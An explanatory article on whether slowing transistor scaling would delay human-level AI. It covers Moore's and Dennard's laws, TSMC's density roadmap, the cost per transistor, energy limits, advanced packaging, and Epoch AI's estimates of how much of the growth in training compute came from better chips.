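# Would the end of Moore's law delay human-level AI, and how much could specialised chips change that?

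## What is Moore's law, and why would its end matter for AI?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economical computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, an American engineer who described the trend in 1965 and later co-founded the chip maker Intel. The law describes what the chip industry achieved over several decades and does not follow from any physical principle.

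Moore's law matters for artificial intelligence because modern AI systems learn by doing enormous amounts of arithmetic, and many forecasts of human-level AI assumed that arithmetic would keep getting cheaper. If transistors stop shrinking, those forecasts may be too early. Judging whether they are requires distinguishing four quantities that are easily confused: how many transistors fit on a given area of chip (transistor density), how much computation a dollar buys, how much computing power AI developers own in total, and what their systems can do. Any one of these can grow while another does not.

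### What Moore claimed

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current flows between two others. The on and off states represent the 1s and 0s of digital computing. A few transistors can form a circuit that computes a simple logical function, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. A processor is made up of a very large number of these circuits.

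Moore based his 1965 forecast on a line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The line in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracked the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more widely, so each component gets cheaper. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and past some point so many chips fail that the cost per component rises again. The cheapest number was about 50 components in 1965, and it had been doubling every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

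So the claim was as much about cost as about the number of transistors. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law still includes cost in its description, with a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Chipmakers could keep fitting more transistors onto a chip even if each transistor stopped getting cheaper, which is one reason people disagree about whether the law still holds.

Ten years later, Moore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in the design of circuits and devices, mostly packing components closer and wasting less area between them.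 He expected growth to slow because he thought this cleverness, the largest of the three contributions, was nearly used up, with perhaps another factor of four to come. So even in its first years, the trend owed a good deal to design as well as to shrinking, and the gains from design ran out first.

The engineer Carver Mead named the law. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy because engineers treated it as a target and worked to deliver the improvements that would keep it true.

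### Why smaller transistors were also faster

A chip with twice the transistors might overheat, so it is not automatically twice as useful. Shrinking transistors was so valuable because of a second regularity, Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when designers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltages, by the same factor κ. Each transistor then takes up 1/κ² of the area and switches κ times faster. Its current and voltage each fall by a factor of κ, so its power falls by a factor of κ². The chip holds κ² times as many transistors, each using 1/κ² of the power, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

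Dennard's group tested this by building transistors at two scales, with κ equal to 5. After rescaling the axes, they found that the electrical curves of the small transistors closely matched those of the large ones. In practice, κ was about 1.4 per manufacturing generation, according to *The Future of Computing Performance*, a 2011 report by the US National Research Council. Each generation therefore brought twice as many transistors, running about 40% faster, for the same power and roughly the same money.

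A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off, and this behaviour did not change as transistors shrank. The 1974 paper had already reported that it depends on temperature, not size, and three decades later it broke the pattern. In 2005, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that designers can lower a chip's supply voltage without losing speed only if they also lower the threshold at which its transistors turn on, and that leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Supply voltages had more or less stopped falling. Designers had also made things worse by doubling clock speeds each generation, faster than shrinking alone allowed, and heat per unit area had risen about thirtyfold.

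Processor performance grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004. After that, as the National Research Council documents, growth slowed and clock speeds stalled, though transistor counts kept rising. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because ever denser chips would eventually have melted. That seems right for the decades before 2005 but too strong for the years since, when designers found other ways to stay within power limits, such as running several slower processors in parallel on one chip. The National Research Council also saw promise in circuits built for one application or algorithm, which is the route AI hardware has taken.

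### Chips, computation and its price

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer and is good at carrying out varied instructions one after another. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a programmable parallel processor that was first made for graphics and now contains units specialised for neural networks. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip designed for one kind of work. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are examples. "AI chip" here means any processor built mainly for neural networks, including the GPUs in today's data centres.

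All of them are limited by the memory wall, the growing gap between how fast chips calculate and how fast memory can supply them with data. According to Constantin's 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff*, calculating speed grew 90,000-fold over twenty years, while the bandwidth of standard memory grew 30-fold.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s), and its price-performance is the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $30,000, or roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year for each dollar, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the H100 cost six times as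 much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That is somewhat faster than the trend across chip generations since the early 2010s, over which Epoch AI finds that price-performance has doubled about every two and a half years.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each, the length of the training run and the share of that time the chips spend calculating, which Constantin put at 30 to 75% at best. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

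Developers also find methods that let a model reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. The studies that *GATE* draws on found that the compute needed for a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. An effective operation costs 1/(H × S) dollars, where H is the number of operations a dollar buys and S is the number of effective operations each real one is worth. Smaller transistors can lower this cost only by raising H.

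### What counts as human-level AI

"Human-level AI" has several definitions, and choosing a different one can change a forecast by years. Here it means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters tend to use more exact definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

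FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared several well-known forecasters using this definition: AI can automate most purely cognitive labour with better quality, speed and cost than humans. This is much looser in scope, because it covers "most" cognitive labour rather than every occupation, but stricter on cost, because the AI has to be cheaper than a person. Since both definitions include cost, chips can affect the date in a second way. A laboratory could build a system with the required abilities and still have to wait for cheaper computation before it met either definition.

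### The argument for delay

The case that the end of Moore's law would postpone human-level AI runs in four steps.

1. Human-level AI needs a certain amount of effective compute.
2. That amount becomes affordable as computation gets cheaper.
3. Computation gets cheaper because transistors shrink.
4. So if transistors stop shrinking, the date moves back.

Forecasters still use the first step. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a model that sets the effective compute required for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Critics object that AI needs more than compute. *GATE* acknowledges that its framework leaves out the availability and quality of data. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found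 that computing resources doubled about every two years while AI papers and patents doubled only every ten. They explain the gap by modelling research as the product of computing, with a weight of about one fifth, and researchers, with the rest, so doubling computing every two years doubles output every ten. However, they derive the weight from the share of research organisations' spending that goes to payroll, and papers are a poor measure of capability. The doubling time on machine-learning benchmarks was 2.5 to 3 years, much closer to that of computing resources.

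The second step leaves out the option of spending more. A developer who wants ten times the compute can buy ten times the chips. By Epoch AI's count, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, far faster than price-performance improves. But spending has limits too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it.

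Specialised chips are relevant to the third step, that computation gets cheaper because transistors shrink. Epoch AI lists transistor density as only one of the main sources of recent gains, alongside better chip architecture and number formats with fewer bits. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU is equivalent to 26 years of CPU improvement at the pace of Moore's law. Developers may also be able to get more out of the hardware they already own. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises an argument by Dan Fu, a vice president at the company, that developers vastly underuse current chips and could gain another order of magnitude by designing software and hardware together. Together AI sells computing services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though Constantin's utilisation figures suggest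 there is at least some room for improvement.

The end of Moore's law would not delay human-level AI if something else sped up to compensate, or if human-level AI arrived before the slowdown had much effect. Otherwise, the length of the delay depends on how fast everything else is growing. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI needs a thousand times today's effective compute, or about ten doublings, and that algorithms double in efficiency every year while chips double in price-performance every two and a half years. With constant spending, that takes about seven years, or ten if chips stop improving, a delay of about three years. If spending also doubles every year, it takes just over four years with improving chips and five without, so the delay shrinks to about ten months.

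This arithmetic assumes that algorithmic progress is independent of hardware, which may be wrong. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. They measure capability by time horizon, the length (in human working time) of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In their model, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving compute growth halves capability growth. If this also held in the illustration with rising spending, the delay would roughly double, to about 20 months.

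Their result assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on the chips they already have. The experimental support is also partial. Across two families of open models, time horizon rose with training compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, which supports the link between compute and capability but does not test whether better algorithms need more compute. They model a slowdown in spending growth and assume that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so an end to hardware gains would add to the delays they project.

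## Has transistor scaling ended?

Transistor scaling has slowed a great deal but has not ended. How much it has slowed depends on whether one measures the number of transistors on a chip, the density of logic circuits, the density of on-chip memory or the cost of each transistor. The names of manufacturing processes (or "nodes") don't show the rate of scaling. The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) points out that they no longer correspond to any physical dimension, so a "2 nm" transistor has no particular part that is 2 nm across.

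### Transistors per chip

Jonathan Koomey has been building a database of processors with colleagues at MIT. In *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026), he plotted the average number of transistors on a CPU in each year from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

AI chips are larger than most CPUs, and they are close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The machine projects light from a patterned mask, called a reticle, onto an area of at most about 850 mm². Nvidia's H100 has an area of 814 mm² and 80 billion transistors, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). In 1975, Moore identified larger chips as one of the sources of growth in transistor counts, but AI chips now have little room to get larger, so a single chip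 can gain many more transistors only if they are packed more densely.

### Logic density

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, publishes the density gain it expects from each new process. TSMC (2025) announced A14, due in 2028, with over 20% more logic density than N2, which went into volume production in late 2025. TSMC (2026) added A13, due in 2029, which saves another 6% of area. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists A14's density as 1.23 times N2's for logic alone, and 1.2 times for a mixed chip of 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits.

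The doubling time is the number of years divided by the base-2 logarithm of the gain. A gain of 1.2 to 1.23 times in about three years therefore implies a doubling every ten to eleven years, compared with every two years under Moore's law. Including A13 barely changes this estimate.

The slowdown began before A14. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists the gains for earlier processes, and the table shows them beside the planned gains.

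| Process | Volume production | Density gain | Memory cell area |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | – | 0.021 µm² |
| N3E | late 2023 | 1.3× N5 | 0.021 µm² |
| N2 | late 2025 | 1.15× N3E | 0.0175 µm² |
| A14 | 2028 | 1.2× N2 | not announced |
| A13 | 2029 | 1.06× A14 (logic) | not announced |

From N5 to N2, the density of a mixed chip rose by a factor of 1.5 in five years, a rate that would double it in about eight and a half years. Density was therefore already growing at roughly a quarter of Moore's rate while AI was advancing quickly.

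AI chips may not use A14 or A13. TSMC now aims those processes at phones and personal computers, and offers data-centre customers a separate line with a new process every two years. The first, A16, is 1.07 to 1.10 times as dense as an improved version of N2 and reaches volume production in 2027. A12 follows in 2029. TSMC has not said how dense A12 will be, but Tom's Hardware expects its gain over A16 to be similar to A14's gain over N2, in which case density would rise at about the same pace in both lines.

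### Memory on the chip

The last column of the table covers SRAM (static random-access memory), the fast memory on the same chip as the arithmetic units. AI chips need a lot of it to get around the memory wall and to save the energy of fetching data from elsewhere. Ho and colleagues report that fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times the roughly 0.15 picojoules needed for a whole 16-bit arithmetic operation.

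SRAM has shrunk far less than logic. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the memory cell in N3E is exactly the same size as the one in N5, and that the cell in the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process was only 5% smaller than N5's. WikiChip Fuse illustrates the effect on a whole chip with a hypothetical design of 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. On TSMC's older 16 nm process, the chip would take up 255 mm², and memory would fill 17.6% of it. On N5, the chip shrinks to 56 mm², but memory's share grows to 22.5%. On the 3 nm process, the chip shrinks only to 44 mm² because the memory does not shrink at all, and memory's share rises to nearly 30%.

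Density rose again with N2, which fits 38 megabits into a square millimetre, compared with 31.8 for N3E, a gain of about 20%. Tom's Hardware called this a major breakthrough, which suggests that expectations had fallen by then. Averaged over the five years since N5, the gain is equivalent to density doubling every 19 years.

### Cost per transistor

The evidence is weakest on cost, because chipmakers do not publish what their wafers cost to make. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year when each new process still doubled density.

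Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm process. Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging according to TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*, said at an industry conference in 2023 that cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm". He showed a chart in which the price of 100 million logic gates stays flat from 28 nm onward.

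Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM had objected to earlier charts of this kind, saying in a keynote that every graph showing costs rising after 28 nm came from one modelled report by the consultancy IBS, according to the design-software company Cadence. Intel was saying at the time that its costs were still falling on schedule, but nobody outside the company could check this. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's roadmap group, has also credited a newer form of lithography with holding down chipmaking costs, according to New Electronics' *The big squeeze*.

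More recent estimates fall between the two positions. In a model by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and estimates their cost, the cost of a logic transistor rises at 2 nm and then falls modestly, according to a 2024 presentation on SemiWiki. SemiAnalysis judged that the density gain of the 3 nm process was at best slightly larger than the increase in wafer cost. These are also outsiders' estimates, and public data may never settle whether costs are flat or still falling slowly. But nobody in the dispute argues that costs still fall by 20 to 30% a year. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* describes the most advanced processes as a premium tier that AI companies pay extra for, whereas they used to make chips cheaper for everyone.

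### The industry's roadmap

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is the industry's joint forecast, and its chapter on logic and memory looks 15 years ahead (IRDS, 2024). An early white paper, reported in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, forecast that transistors would keep shrinking until about 2024, when the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, would reach a floor of 24 nm. The gate pitch is still about 48 nm on 3 nm processes, and the roadmap's 2022 edition projected that it would shrink only to 38 nm by 2037, as Ho and colleagues note.

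Meanwhile, the forecast end of shrinking moved later. The roadmap's 2022 edition, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, expected shrinking to "slow down and saturate around 2028". Since then the roadmap has delayed another milestone, a half-pitch (half the spacing between lines) of 8 nm, from 2028 to 2033. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective on a 2021 essay about Moore's law, leaves open whether such delays mean that shrinking has reached a limit or that engineers keep finding easier gains and putting off the hard steps. The roadmap gives the second explanation, that cleverer circuit layouts and better packaging have made finer spacing less urgent.

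The gate-pitch figures suggest that both are true. Gates are twice as far apart as the early paper predicted, so gate spacing shrank much less than expected. Density still rose because designers found other ways to shrink cells, the small standard blocks from which they build logic. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that imec, a Belgian chip research centre, also expects density to depend increasingly on cell size.

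### What stops transistors from shrinking

Leakage limits how short a transistor's gate can be, because a gate that is too short cannot fully shut off the channel, the path the current takes. Engineers have dealt with this by making the channel thinner and wrapping the gate around more of it. According to an analysis on SemiWiki, a flat transistor with a gate on one side needs a gate length of about 30 nm. FinFETs, in which the gate covers three sides of a thin fin, and nanosheets, in which it surrounds the channel, have channels only about 5 nm thick and can use shorter gates. Channels made of 2D materials, which are less than 1 nm thick, might bring the gate length down to about 5 nm.

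However, the gate pitch includes more than the gate length. It also includes the metal contact that carries current to the transistor and two insulating spacers between the contact and the gate. These cannot shrink much, because narrow contacts have high resistance and thin spacers let the gate and contact interfere with each other. Even with 2D materials, the SemiWiki analysis puts the minimum pitch at about 30 nm, compared with about 50 nm today. Together with shorter cells, this would allow around 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with fewer than 300 million when the analysis appeared in 2024. At Moore's pace, this fivefold gain would have taken under five years. The analysis projects about 757 million by 2034, and 2D materials no earlier than the mid-2030s.

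Silicon may have a little further to go, since Intel has made transistors with a gate length of 6 nm. But according to 3D InCites' *3D integration themes become a reality at IEDM 2024* (2025), Victor Moroz of the chip-design software company Synopsys said in late 2024 that channels could not shrink much further and that 2D materials did not yet perform well enough. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer*, reports that imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML have since built 2D transistors on standard production tools, and that 94% of them worked. This is evidence that factories could make such transistors, but the gates were 28 nm long, so it does not yet show that factories could make them very small.

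Cost limits lithography as much as physics does. The finest patterns today require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and a newer "High-NA" version, with optics that gather light over a wider angle, can print finer ones. TSMC does not plan to use High-NA machines for any process through 2029, and one of its executives called them "very, very expensive". Intel intends to start using them in 2027 or 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, also said that a new process now takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026).

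Heat is the remaining constraint. Since Dennard scaling ended, packing transistors more tightly has tended to concentrate more heat, and Luc Van den hove of imec has described a "power wall", with chips becoming harder to power and to cool. For the next few years, though, power use per transistor is falling faster than density is rising. A14 uses 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed. Even with 1.2 times as many transistors in the same area, an A14 chip running at that speed would give off 10 to 16% less heat per square millimetre.

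### How much more efficient can chips become?

Even if transistors could shrink indefinitely, each calculation would use some energy. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is a few times 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Real transistors need ten to a hundred times more to hold a bit reliably, and a single arithmetic operation uses many transistors.

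Ho and colleagues estimated the practical minimum for today's kind of chip by adding up two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The second term covers the wires, which now seem to use more energy than the transistors. The capacitance of a metre of wire has stayed about the same for at least 15 years, so savings have to come from shorter wires or lower voltage. Voltage matters most because energy use rises with its square. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the estimate allows for 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Below 0.1 volts, the difference between a transistor's on and off currents would be too small. By the same estimate, leakage would add little energy use as long as voltages stay within this range.

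They gave each quantity a range, some spanning a factor of 100, and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. If energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, that equals about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation either way runs from about 40 times to about 1,000 times. GPU efficiency has recently doubled every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

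Energy is currently a small part of the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. If chips became ten times cheaper but no more energy-efficient, electricity would cost as much as the chip, and further cuts in chip prices would have less and less effect on the total cost.

The estimate excludes analogue and optical computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible logic, which recovers energy instead of turning it into heat. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the theoretical physical limit on computing speed is about 35 orders of magnitude above current speeds. But nobody knows how to build a computer anywhere near that limit, so the limit has little bearing on AI in the next few decades.

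### When will GPUs stop improving?

In *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate when GPU progress will end. They collected data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores (small processing units that work in parallel) explained almost all the growth in speed. They took transistor size from the name of the manufacturing process. They extended both trends until each reached a limit. For transistor size, they used a range of limits that starts at 0.7 nm and lies mostly below 3 nm. For cores, they assumed that designers could not go far below the smallest number of transistors per core seen so far, about 600,000.

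Across a thousand simulations, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 in the median case, and the number of cores stops growing around 2033. Speed plateaus between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

Current chips have only just reached the bottom of the forecast range. The H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second, and the RTX 5090, a 2025 graphics card, about 1.05 × 10¹⁴, according to Nvidia's specifications. Epoch AI finds that the raw speed of GPUs has grown by around 20% a year. If that growth continued from the H100, GPUs would reach the top of the range in about 2037. Chips so far are consistent with the forecast, but they cannot confirm the plateau, which was not expected before 2027.

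A more serious problem is that the model treats process names as sizes. In 2026 IBM announced a prototype it calls a 0.7 nm chip, and 0.7 nm is the smallest size the model allows. If process names were real dimensions, going from 2 nm to 0.7 nm would raise density about eightfold, but IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* reports roughly a doubling. The model also assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their historical rate until they hit the limit, which TSMC's roadmap already contradicts. Slower shrinking would mean less progress each year but a later plateau.

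The forecast is even less informative about AI chips. It leaves out tensor cores, the units that do most of a GPU's work on neural networks. With these, the H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about 15 times as fast as it does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also ignored 3D designs, which are the main reason to think density can keep rising.

### Raising density without shrinking

One such change, backside power delivery, is already on its way into production. Chips have traditionally carried both power and signals in wiring layers above the transistors, where the two compete for space. Moving the power lines to the other side of the silicon makes each cell smaller even if none of its parts shrink. TSMC's A16 uses this method, and its density gain of 7 to 10% gives an idea of the benefit. A chipmaker can make this move only once, though later processes can refine it.

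Stacking transistors offers more density. Digital logic uses two complementary types of transistor, which today sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, places one on top of the other. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* reports that imec expects CFETs to raise density by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and their development to be complete by 2034. Two years before that report, TechInsights forecast that CFETs would arrive around 2029. CFETs may not make transistors cheaper, since building two layers takes more work than building one. In the TechInsights model, the first CFET process raises the cost of a logic transistor.

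IBM's prototype uses a related design, called a nanostack. IBM bonds two wafers with a very thin insulating layer and staggers the upper transistors relative to the lower ones. Each layer can use its own channel material, so engineers can optimise the two types of transistor separately. IBM reports a 40% improvement in SRAM scaling, along with 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency than its 2 nm prototype. According to its press release, IBM has so far demonstrated working inverters, the simplest logic circuits. Peddie's *IBM pushes chips below 1 nm* reports that the company expects commercial production within five years.

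TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* notes that IBM announced its 2 nm device in 2021, so the density of IBM's laboratory devices has doubled in five years. That is about twice the rate on TSMC's roadmap and less than half the rate of Moore's law. If nanostacks or CFETs reach factories in the early 2030s, density could grow faster for a generation or two, but the announced gains are too small and too far apart to restore a two-year doubling.

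### Joining more silicon together

Packages have been growing much faster. TSMC's CoWoS technology places several processor chips and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base that connects them. Its largest packages now have 5.5 times the area of a single reticle. TSMC plans a version with 14 times that area in 2028, holding about ten large processor chips and 20 memory stacks, and a wafer-sized system of 40 reticles in 2029. These plans can slip as well, since a year earlier TSMC had scheduled the wafer-sized system for 2027. Still, going from 5.5 to 14 reticles in two years would be faster than Moore's law. Intel also expects to use packaging to reach a trillion transistors by 2030. SPIE's *Chip manufacturers discuss advanced lithography challenges and solutions* reports that Anne Kelleher, then Intel's head of technology development, promised that number for a packaged product, not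 a single chip.

None of this makes transistors denser. A package with twice as many transistors needs about twice the silicon and, other things being equal, twice the power. Stacking finished chips saves area and shortens the wires between them, but it requires just as many chips. Stacking transistors, by contrast, fits more logic onto each chip.

Packaging can still make computation cheaper in other ways. A defect ruins less silicon when chips are small, and manufacturers can use an older, cheaper process for memory when it doesn't share a chip with logic. The SemiWiki presentation cites a 2021 study which found that splitting a large chip into several smaller ones could halve its cost, even with the extra assembly included. Shorter connections to memory also reduce the time processors spend waiting for data. But manufacturers can split up a design only so far. Beyond that, buying a larger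 package mostly means buying more chips at once, which increases a developer's total computing power but does little to increase computation per dollar.

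## How much of AI's growth in computing power came from better chips?

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. Developers got the rest by using more chips and running them for longer. The share from better chips was small because budgets were growing so fast. In 2025, when spending grew more slowly, better chips accounted for more than half of the growth in the AI computing power sold worldwide.

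### Splitting up the growth

Epoch AI estimated how quickly chip speed, the number of chips and training time have grown since 2018 for models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity over time, which assumes that the quantity grows by the same factor every year. It then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to get a range of estimates for each growth rate.

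| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms, because the factors multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 are about 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, which sum to 1.29, and 0.34 is 27% of that. As a simpler example, if a developer uses four times as many chips and each is twice as fast, training compute rises eightfold. That is three doublings, one of which comes from faster chips.

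Multiplying the three rates gives growth of only about 3.6 times a year, but Epoch AI's direct estimate for training compute is 4.2 times a year. They differ because developers don't publish every figure for every model, so each trend is fitted to a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3 times a year, close to the direct estimate. The remaining factor, utilisation, seems to have risen by about 10% a year, which would account for 7% of the growth, but only 22 models had data on it.

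The share of growth due to better chips also depends somewhat on the starting date. From 2017, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which would raise that share to about a third if the other two rates stayed the same. Among the five largest models, the number of chips mattered more, accounting for 48% of the growth.

A bigger problem is that this method counts a larger, more expensive chip as a better one. Separating growth in spending from growth in computation per dollar avoids this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar must therefore have grown about 1.43-fold a year (5/3.5), which accounts for 22% of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. Data on the largest closed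 models have been scarce since early 2025, so the recent trend is less certain.

The two methods therefore give similar shares, 27% and 22%. But both only divide up the growth that occurred, so they can't show what would have happened without better chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a Jevons paradox, in which use of computation grows faster than its price falls, so total spending rises. If companies spent more partly because chips had improved, better chips caused more of the growth than these shares suggest.

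### Computation per dollar

Estimates of how quickly price-performance improves range from about 30% to 50% a year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 is at the top of this range (49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%). For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so that using shorter numbers would not by itself count as an improvement.

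Most of this improvement came in one jump. Until mid-2024, price-performance rose by only 6% a year, because buyers mostly kept buying the H100 at nearly the same price. Nvidia then released its Blackwell chips. The GB200 offers about 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the later GB300 about 2.3 times. Blackwell's share of spending on AI chips rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and over this period price-performance improved at a rate close to doubling every year.

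Export controls also contributed to the pattern. About a tenth of spending in 2024 went on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed mainly for export under US restrictions. It offers a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 had disappeared from the sales figures by the end of 2025, which raised average performance per dollar without any improvement in the chips themselves.

Longer series give slower growth:

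| Hardware | Period | Performance measure | Growth per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPU models (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% a year | 2.5 years |
| 26 of these used for machine learning (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% a year | 2.1 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% a year | 2.0 years |
| AI chips, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% a year | 1.7 years |

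The third row comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers 102 chips. Across these chips, 16-bit speed rose by 62% a year and launch prices by 15%, so speed per dollar rose by 41% a year. Earlier Epoch AI studies had found slower growth, with speed rising by 36% a year per chip and 30% per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI included 170 devices, some seldom used, from several makers. It also separated ordinary arithmetic from the work of tensor cores, whereas Del Sozzo's group combined them because the two share limited space on the chip.

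Combining them makes sense for AI, since neural networks run mostly on tensor cores. But the 41% then includes two gains that may not recur. One comes from the series switching from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds, because Nvidia's chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016. The other comes from tensor cores, which arrived in 2017. The price data is also weak, because large customers negotiate privately and the study had to leave about a third of the chips out of its per-dollar figures.

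It is too early to conclude that price-performance has begun improving faster. The 1.7-year doubling time has an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years, which slightly overlaps the 2.2 to 2.7 years that Epoch AI gives for its 470 GPUs. The recent series also covers only three years and one major change of chip generation, so starting or ending it a year earlier could have given a very different rate.

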